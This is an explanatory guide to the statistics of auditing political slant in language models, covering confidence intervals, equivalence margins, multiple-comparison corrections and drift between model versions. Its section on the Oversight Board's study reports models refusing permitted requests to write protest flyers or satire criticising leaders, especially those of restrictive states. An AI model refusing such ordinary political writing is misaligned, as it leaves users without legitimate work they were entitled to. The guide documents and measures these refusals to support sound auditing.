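The auditor should apply the formula to each question before averaging. Applying it to the average rate instead gives too high a figure unless every question has the same rate, as Bay and Yearick show. In the example with an average of 30% and α = 0.6, the correct figure for five answers is 62%, while 1 − 0.7⁵ gives 83%.

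If the auditor has more than k answers to a question, the best estimate is the share of all possible sets of k that include a critical one. With two critical answers out of 20, and k = 5, that is

1 − C(18, 5) / C(20, 5) = 1 − 8,568 / 15,504 ≈ 45%

The chance of at least one critical answer in k answers is a poor measure for comparing how a model usually treats two parties. If a model criticises one party in 5% of answers and the other in 20%, the chance of at least one critical answer in 60 is 95% for the first and almost 100% for the second, which hides most of the fourfold difference. An auditor who uses this measure should always state k and also publish the percentage of answers that criticise each party.

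### The Oversight Board's study

In July 2026 the Oversight Board published the most detailed recent test of whether models will criticise governments. It tested ten models from six companies on criticism of the authorities in ten jurisdictions. Five of the jurisdictions (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against such criticism. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or don't enforce them. The Board chose four targets in each jurisdiction: a named leader, a high office, a governing institution and the government as a whole.

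In March 2026, the team sent seven requests about every target, five times each. Two requests were for criticism, one as a protest flyer and one as a satirical limerick. Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, and two were for material that justified violence or joked about it. Technical failures reduced the 14,000 possible answers to 13,524. The team sent all the requests in English from Australia, through a developer API, at a temperature of 1.0. The system prompt told the models to follow the user's instructions exactly, and the team switched off the cloud providers' extra safety filters, so users of the consumer chatbots may see different refusal rates.

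The models refused 14% of the requests for criticism in the permissive jurisdictions and 34% in the restrictive ones. (The coding errors discussed earlier hardly affect this gap.) Refusals of the other requests didn't differ significantly between the two groups. The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
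| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These figures come from the report's text, and some conflict with its separate table on Taiwan. In that table, Gemini 3 Flash refused 25% of requests for criticism of Taiwan's authorities, but according to the text it refused none anywhere. The table's figures for the two Gemini and two DeepSeek models match the text if the Gemini and DeepSeek labels are swapped, and the text's figure for GPT-5.2 matches the table's row for GPT-5 mini. It isn't clear which labels are right. The mix-up doesn't affect the overall figures of 14% and 34%, but anyone quoting a figure for one of these models should check it against the raw data.

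For three models, the report also describes each flyer request about a named leader. The table shows how many of the five requests each model refused.

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| King Norodom Sihamoni, Cambodia | not stated | 5 | 5 |
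| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| King Charles III, Britain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Several of these refusals were intermittent. Gemini refused to criticise Xi three times and complied twice, so the interval for its refusal rate runs from 15% to 95%. A journalist who asked only once could have reported either that Gemini protects Xi or that it criticises him freely.

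Gemini and Llama show a milder form of the contrast between models A and B. Each refused 16 of the 25 requests about leaders in the five restrictive jurisdictions. Llama's refusals were almost all or nothing for each leader, while Gemini's were more mixed. Judging by these counts, someone who asked Llama three times for a flyer about one of these leaders, picked at random, would get three refusals 60% of the time, compared with 38% for Gemini. With only five answers per leader, this difference could be due to chance, but if real, it would matter to a user deciding whether to try again.

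When the models did give an opinion, they were more likely to say that users should support the authorities in permissive jurisdictions than in restrictive ones. However, they were also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to join a protest against the authorities in restrictive jurisdictions, which the Board coded as favourable to those authorities. The reasoning behind 57% of these 232 answers mentioned "risk", compared with 12% of the 145 equivalent answers about permissive jurisdictions. Many of the answers about restrictive jurisdictions may therefore have been warnings about the user's safety rather than praise for the government, and a codebook should have separate codes for the two.

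### Four thousand answers or ten jurisdictions?

Each group of jurisdictions accounts for about 2,000 requests for criticism (10 models × 5 jurisdictions × 4 targets × 2 requests × 5 repeats). If all the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/2,000 + 1/2,000)) ≈ 0.0135

where 0.24 is the refusal rate in both groups combined. The 20-point gap would be about 15 standard errors from zero, or z ≈ 15, and chance would be out of the question.

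That degree of certainty is about right for a claim about these ten jurisdictions, models and sets of requests. But the study's main question is whether models refuse more often where the law restricts speech, and for that question the sample is only ten jurisdictions. The simplest test ranks them by refusal rate. According to the report, Taiwan has the fifth-highest rate, and the five restrictive jurisdictions fill the other places in the top six. If the laws were unrelated to refusals, each of the 252 ways to assign five of the ten ranks to the restrictive group would be equally likely. Only one is more extreme than the observed ranking, with all five restrictive jurisdictions at the top. Counting these two rankings and their mirror images gives a p-value of 4/252 = 0.016, by the same logic as the permutation test described earlier. This is still good evidence, but far weaker than a z-score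 of 15 suggests.

The Board used a more detailed method, a *generalized linear mixed model*. For each request, the model estimates

log-odds of refusal = baseline + effect of restrictive laws + model + jurisdiction + target

The odds are the probability of refusal divided by the probability of compliance. The last three terms are *random effects*, which let some AI models, jurisdictions and targets have higher refusal rates than others. The jurisdiction effect stops 400 answers about Thailand from counting as 400 separate pieces of evidence about restrictive laws.

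The estimated effect for requests for criticism was 2.16, with a standard error of 0.58 and a z-score of 3.69. A normal distribution gives a p-value of about 0.0002. With only ten jurisdictions, a t distribution with eight degrees of freedom is safer, and it gives a p-value of about 0.006.

The effect corresponds to an odds ratio of 8.63 (95% interval 2.75 to 27.10). If a model refuses 5% of requests about a target in a permissive jurisdiction, the estimate implies that it would refuse 31% of comparable requests in a restrictive one (interval 13% to 59%), which makes refusal about six times as likely, not 8.63 times. The average refusal rates of 14% and 34% give an odds ratio of only 3.2, because they mix models that never refuse with models that often do.

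The mixed model, as the report describes it, has no term that lets the effect of restrictive laws differ between AI models, even though the effect ranges from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 43 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The odds ratio is therefore an average over the ten models in the study, and its interval is probably too narrow for a claim about language models in general.

The team chose the five restrictive and five permissive jurisdictions deliberately, and no statistical method can make up for that. The restrictive ones are prominent in debates about content moderation. Models may have seen far more text about Thailand's law against insulting the king than about similar but less famous laws, so the gap could be smaller elsewhere.

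The comparison also can't show that the laws cause the refusals. Suzor, a Board member who worked on the study, writes in *An Export We Don't Want* that "we don't know exactly why this is happening", and mentions biases in the training data and interactions between safety measures as possible causes. The results for Taiwan suggest that a jurisdiction's own laws aren't the whole explanation. Taiwan doesn't punish political criticism, yet the models refused about 24% of requests for criticism of its authorities, compared with 11% for the other four permissive jurisdictions. Turkey does punish such criticism, but Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every flyer about its president.

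An auditor can avoid hand-picking countries by including all of them or drawing a random sample from a list. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models 39 survey questions about national leaders, covering 197 states. In English, every model rated the leaders of democracies higher on average than authoritarian leaders, by 0.14 to 0.24 on a scale from −1 to +1. This doesn't contradict the Oversight Board's results, because a model can rate a leader poorly and still refuse to write a flyer against him. But the study asked each question about a leader only once, at a temperature of 0, so it can't show whether criticism appears in only some answers. A stronger design would cover as many countries and repeat each request, as the Board did.

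### Sentences for the report

An auditor should state the number of critical answers, the total number of answers and the request that produced them. The claim should be limited to what the design covers. The figures in these example sentences are invented, except in the last sentence, which describes the Oversight Board's study.

> Model X criticised the government of country Y in 3 of 5 answers to one request for a protest flyer (60%, exact 95% interval 15% to 95%).

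> None of 60 answers to this request criticised the government, so the true rate is probably below 5% (one-sided 95% bound).

> The model rarely makes this criticism, which we found in 1 of 400 answers to the same question (0.25%, exact 95% interval 0.01% to 1.4%).

> Across 40 questions with 20 answers each, the model criticised the government in 50% of answers. It did so every time on 12 questions, never on 11 and sometimes on 17. A user who asked one of the 40 questions five times would see at least one critical answer 68% of the time, on average.

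A study tested ten models in March 2026. They refused 34% of requests to criticise the authorities in five selected jurisdictions that enforce laws against such criticism, and 14% in five that do not. At least three of the models showed little or no difference. The study does not establish that the laws caused the refusals, or that the gap would be the same in other countries.

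## When may an audit call a model slanted, neutral or different from another?

An auditor should call a model slanted only with evidence that its slant isn't zero and is large enough to matter, and neutral only with evidence that any slant is too small to matter. Calling it different from another model requires comparing the two directly. Many audits have too little data to support any of these three claims, and auditors should report this when it happens.

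### Slanted by enough to matter

The usual test for slant checks whether the 95% interval excludes the reference point, which is 0 in the sample target quantity. With enough data, even a trivial slant will meet this criterion. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what models can report about their own computation, notes that with its more than 11,000 paired trials, an effect far too small to matter would still differ significantly from chance.

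The auditor therefore needs a *margin*, the smallest slant that would matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, says researchers should choose and justify the margin before they see the data. A *minimum-effect test* then checks whether the slant exceeds the margin. A simple version requires the whole 95% interval to lie beyond it.

The table applies a margin of 0.10 to five invented results, where positive numbers mean a slant to the right.

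| Slant | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.12 to 0.28 | 0.13 to 0.27 | Slanted by enough to matter |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.25 | 0.07 to 0.23 | Slanted, but perhaps by too little to matter |
| 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.05 | Slanted, but by too little to matter |
| 0.03 | 0.042 | −0.05 to 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.10 | Neutral within the margin, narrowly |
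| 0.03 | 0.08 | −0.13 to 0.19 | −0.10 to 0.16 | Inconclusive |

The last three models have the same estimated slant, and only the amount of data separates the conclusions.

### Why "not significant" doesn't mean neutral

A test can miss a real slant if the audit is small or the answers vary a lot. In the role-play benchmark by Khetan and Khetan, Grok averaged −7.81 over 20 scenarios on a scale from −100 (right) to +100 (left), which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.27). But its scores had a standard deviation of 30.83, so the 95% interval runs from about −22 to +7 and includes a substantial slant to the right. If Grok's scores had varied as little as Claude's, which had a standard deviation of 12.98, the same average would have been significant (p ≈ 0.014). An auditor who treats every non-significant result as neutral is therefore more likely to miss a slant in a model whose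 scores vary widely.

The Swedish study of writing tasks by Bruinsma and colleagues found no significant party differences, but for the same reason, that result alone doesn't support the "middle-ground" headline from Chalmers University of Technology.

An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. It starts by assuming that the slant is at least as large as the margin, and the audit has to rule this out in both directions. Suppose the slant is 0.03, the standard error is 0.042 (about what 60 questions with five answers each gave earlier) and the margin is 0.10. The auditor divides the distance from the estimate to each end of the margin by the standard error:

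(0.10 − 0.03) / 0.042 = 1.67

(0.03 + 0.10) / 0.042 = 3.10

Both results must exceed 1.645, the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level. They do, so the model narrowly passes. The auditor can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% interval, 0.03 ± 1.645 × 0.042, lies entirely between −0.10 and 0.10. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% at its own end. With a margin of 0.05, the first calculation gives (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.042 = 0.48, so the model fails.

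The model passes at the 0.10 margin so narrowly that the result depends on the formula. With 60 questions, using Student's t distribution instead of the normal distribution raises the cutoff from 1.645 to 1.671. This moves the upper end of the interval from 0.099 to 0.1002, and the model fails. The auditor should therefore choose both the formula and the margin in advance.

Some audits are too small for any model to pass. The 90% interval in this example is 0.14 wide, so it can't fit between −0.05 and 0.05 whatever the estimate. For a model with no slant at all to pass 80% of the time, the audit needs

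n = 2.93² × (between + within / K) / margin²

questions, where K is the number of answers to each. With the variances used earlier and five answers per question, that is 90 questions for a margin of 0.10 and about 360 for a margin of 0.05. An audit with 60 questions would pass a perfectly neutral model only a little over half the time, even at 0.10.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports the tightest margin its data support instead of choosing one. In this example, that margin would be 0.03 + 1.645 × 0.042 = 0.099. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds" because they show which effects the data rule out, but not whether the remaining effects are negligible. An auditor should publish the bound so that readers can apply their own margins, but should call a model "neutral" only by a margin fixed in advance.

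### Who should set the margin?

Neither a developer nor a critic should set the margin alone, because a developer benefits from a wide margin and a critic from a narrow one. OpenAI, for example, designed and ran its own test of political bias and described its models as "near-objective" on neutral or slightly slanted prompts.

Published margins vary. Timoneda registered a neutral range of 4 to 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 before collecting the main data, and used opinion surveys to justify that range for abortion. The range is equivalent to a margin of 0.20 on a scale from −1 to +1. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compared models on another kind of task, set a margin of 5 percentage points because the gaps between better and worse models were 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers can see whether the conclusion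 depends on the margin.

Setting the margin by comparison with worse models is risky in a political audit. If the most slanted model on the market scored 0.80, a slant of 0.08 would look negligible, whatever its effect on users. It makes more sense to base the margin on consequences. If a chatbot gives a million political answers a day, a slant of 0.05 means 50,000 more of them favour one side than the other. An auditor could also set the margin at the smallest slant that readers from both parties notice.

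For a government contract, the buyer should set the margin, ideally after consulting reviewers from the left and the right, because the buyer has to decide what counts as a breach. The margin should be the same in both directions, since a wider margin on one side would favour that side.

### When an average of zero hides a slant

A model can pass an equivalence test on its average and still be slanted on individual questions. A between-question variance of 0.08 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.28, so a model with an average of exactly zero could still have a typical lean of 28 points in either direction on a single question. An auditor should publish this spread next to the average.

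An audit can call a model neutral in every policy area only if the model passes a separate test in each one. These tests need no correction for their number, because a single failure defeats the claim, but they do require many questions. With a margin of 0.10, six areas at 90 questions each require 540 questions. Even then, a perfectly neutral model with an 80% chance of passing each test would pass all six only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶).

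Debevc and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove that a model is centrist, since random guessing would also average zero in their design. Refusals also pull the score towards zero if the auditor scores them at the midpoint. Before calling a model neutral, the auditor should check how often it refused, how often it gave a balanced answer and how much its choices depended on option order.

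### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose model A has a slant of 0.13 and model B a slant of 0.03, each with a standard error of 0.042. A's slant is significant and B's isn't, but this doesn't show that the models differ. The auditor has to test the difference, 0.10. If the two estimates came from unrelated sets of questions, the difference would have a standard error of √(0.042² + 0.042²) = 0.059 and a 95% interval from −0.02 to 0.22.

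If both models answered the same questions, the auditor can do better by subtracting B's average score on each question from A's, as when comparing two forms of a question. Miller gives a formula for the standard error of the difference:

SE = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × r )

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions. With r = 0.7, the standard error falls to 0.033 and the interval narrows to 0.04 to 0.16, so the models do differ. Correlations this high are realistic. In the Swedish study, each model's average correlation with the other five ranged from 0.63 for Grok to 0.82 for Gemini.

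Averaging repeated answers to each question raises the correlation by reducing chance variation. With the variances used earlier, two models with identical stances on every question would have a correlation of only 0.40 with one answer per question, but 0.77 with five.

Readers often compare models by checking whether their error bars overlap, which can mislead in both directions. The separate 95% intervals for A and B overlap (0.05 to 0.21 and −0.05 to 0.11), even though the paired comparison finds a difference. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* points out that, for independent estimates of equal precision, two 95% intervals that only just touch imply a p-value of about 0.006, well below 0.05. If the bars show one standard error and only just touch, the p-value is about 0.16. The auditor should therefore publish the difference with its interval. Miller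 also recommends publishing the correlation.

To claim that two models are equally slanted, the auditor should run an equivalence test on the question-by-question differences.

### Testing hundreds of issues at once

An auditor may want to know which issues a model is slanted on. The Swedish study covered six models and 107 issues, so testing each model on each issue would take 642 tests. If no model had a slant on any issue, about 32 of those tests would still be significant at the 5% level, and an auditor who published only those results would be reporting slant that didn't exist.

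The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Here the threshold becomes 0.05 / 642 = 0.00008, so a slant has to be at least 3.95 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96, to count as significant. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it misses many real slants. *Holm's method* gives the same protection and misses slightly fewer. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 642, the next with 0.05 / 641 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

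The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is less strict than Holm's. It allows some false positives but keeps their expected share of the published findings at or below 5%. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × its rank / 642, and reports that result and all those with smaller p-values. If 100 issues pass, about five at most should be false alarms on average. This method suits a first search for issues that deserve a closer look, while Holm's is better for a public accusation about a particular issue.

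These corrections change which results count as significant, but not the estimates. The slants that pass a strict threshold are often those that chance has exaggerated. A *multilevel model* addresses this by pulling each estimate towards the model's average:

estimate = average + w × (observed slant − average)

where w = between / (between + within / K). With the earlier variances and five answers per issue, w is 0.77. If the model's average slant is 0.05 and its observed slant on an issue is 0.60, the estimate becomes 0.05 + 0.77 × 0.55 = 0.47. With only one answer per issue, w falls to 0.40, and a single right-wing answer, an observed slant of 1, becomes an estimate of 0.43.

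Keller and colleagues recommend related statistical models for tests of ability, partly because they also estimate the difficulty of each question. In a political audit, the counterpart of difficulty is a question's tendency to draw left-wing or right-wing answers from every language model. Estimating this tendency can help auditors distinguish a slanted question from a slanted language model.

A multilevel model can pull an estimate too far towards the overall average if the language model treats that issue differently from the rest. If a language model leans left on culture and right on economics, the auditor should pull each estimate towards the average for its own policy area. Multilevel estimates also don't limit the number of false positives the way a correction for multiple comparisons does. An auditor can sensibly publish multilevel estimates for all the issues and use a correction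 to decide which ones to name as slanted. A single main test, chosen in advance, needs no correction.

### When the model changes

Later versions of a model can behave very differently from the one audited. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) measured how consistently models treat politically opposed requests. GPT-5 scored 64.7%, GPT-5.1 52.1%, GPT-5.2 43.0% and GPT-5.5 57.2%. Yet *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that model cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, often repeat a score from one version to the next without giving the date of the test.

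Several studies have found that newer model versions moved to the right or became less left-leaning. *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time* (2026) found this across 4,000 answers from successive GPT versions. *Changing Tunes* put 200 political questions to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic every week for 36 weeks. The models generally stayed neutral, but they hedged more over time and their answers shifted slightly to the right, often when a new version came out.

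An average can also hide a change between versions of a model. Timoneda compared Grok 3's answers on abortion from February 2026 with Grok 4.3's from July. With refusals scored at the midpoint, the averages were 5.10 and 4.72 on a scale from 0 (illegal) to 10 (legal). But when it took a position with strongly liberal users, Grok 3 averaged 9.2, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7. Grok 3 is no longer available, so the comparison was possible only because Timoneda had saved its answers.

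Some changes happen without a new version name. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, tested five chatbot set-ups through their ordinary consumer interfaces, twice a day for 30 days from September 13. Each one scored the long-term effects of 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5, and also rated 15 possible reforms. Three services changed during the month:

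- On five days, Claude Opus 5 gave far more scores of zero, 8% at one setting and 14% at another, compared with 2.5% or less at other times. This stopped on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and the cause is unknown.
- Mistral's scores for presidential actions became milder, falling from an average size of 3.20 to 2.50, on the day its interface changed. Users saw little more than a renamed option.
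- On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that its training data ended in August 2026 instead of January. On those days it wrote longer comments and gave about twice as many zeros.

An auditor who tested Opus 5 only on the unusual days would have found a more neutral model than most users had that month. Still, these changes affected the strength of the judgments more than their direction. Averaged over the month, all five set-ups ranked the last four administrations in the same order. For every model except Mistral, scores given to the same action 25 days apart typically differed less than scores given on the same day by models from different companies.

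Vasilyev found the unusual Opus days by looking at the data, so a significance test on those days would have been biased. He instead compared all days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all days after it, a split that the results couldn't influence. Eleven of the 12 measures still differed significantly.

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues for replacing one-off audits with continuous ones. Metaxa and Engler's project, AI Watchman, queries models on hundreds of topics every week. It recorded an apparent jump in GPT-5's refusals on abortion while the Texas legislature was debating a bill on abortion medication, and a return to normal a week later. They accept that such timing doesn't prove a cause. Testing 200 topics a week at the 5% level would also produce about ten false alarms each week even if nothing had changed, so an auditor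 should confirm a spike with fresh answers before reporting it.

To measure change reliably, the auditor should request a dated version of the model where the provider offers one, because a general name such as "latest" can point to a new model at any time. The audits should also share questions in the same forms. The standard error of the change is 0.033 for repeated questions with a correlation of 0.7, but 0.059 if every question is new, as calculated above for unrelated sets. The auditor can add questions to cover new issues but should leave them out of the trend.

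The auditor's own tools can change too. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) traced a sudden change in GPT-4o's answers in October 2024 to a known update. But an earlier change, on September 3, appeared in several GPT and Claude models at once, and the known updates don't explain it. When models from two companies change on the same day, the auditor should also suspect the software that collects or processes the answers. The auditor can test for this by including a downloaded model whose weights never change. If its scores move as well, the audit is probably the cause. Recoding the old answers with the current judge model will show whether the judge has changed.

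### What to fix in advance and what to publish

*Preregistration* means putting a dated plan in a public archive before collecting data, so that the auditor can't choose the design after seeing which one gives the most striking result. The plan should state the target quantity, the questions and their forms, the number of answers, the coding rules, the main test, the margin and the stopping rule.

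Auditors can change their plans if they document the changes. Timoneda's registration specified the scripts, the scoring, the number of conversations and the rule for choosing models. Two dated amendments, made before the main analysis, corrected the choice of Mistral model and raised the number of conversations in each condition from 3 to 50. The paper labels later additions, such as the analysis of replies before the main question, as exploratory.

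With the results, the auditor should publish:

- the target quantity, the margin and the dated plan, with any departures from it
- every question, its weight and all its forms
- the model name requested and the one the provider returned, the dates, the route (chatbot or API), the system prompt and all settings
- the numbers of questions, clusters and answers, and the method behind each standard error
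- all failures, including refusals, blank or cut-off answers, and retries
- the codebook, the version of the judge model, every code and the human-coded sample
- every raw answer

Failures matter because they may not occur at random. Bruinsma and colleagues discovered only in a later check that 7% of DeepSeek's answers were blank, nearly all because the model had hit the length limit. Developers may train later models on published questions, so an auditor who plans to repeat the audit could hold some back until the series ends.

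Several general reporting standards appeared in 2026. *GUIDE-LLM* is a checklist for behavioural and social science studies that use language models. More than 80 experts designed it, according to LMU Munich's *We introduce GUIDE-LLM* (2026), and *Nature Human Behaviour* published the accompanying article, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026), in July. In the United States, NIST invited comments until March 31 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft of voluntary practices for testing language models. The draft covers choosing a test, running it, and analysing and reporting the results, according to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, also gives advice on evaluations but does not cover how to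 build them or interpret their results. An auditor who follows it still has to decide how small a slant must be to count as neutral.
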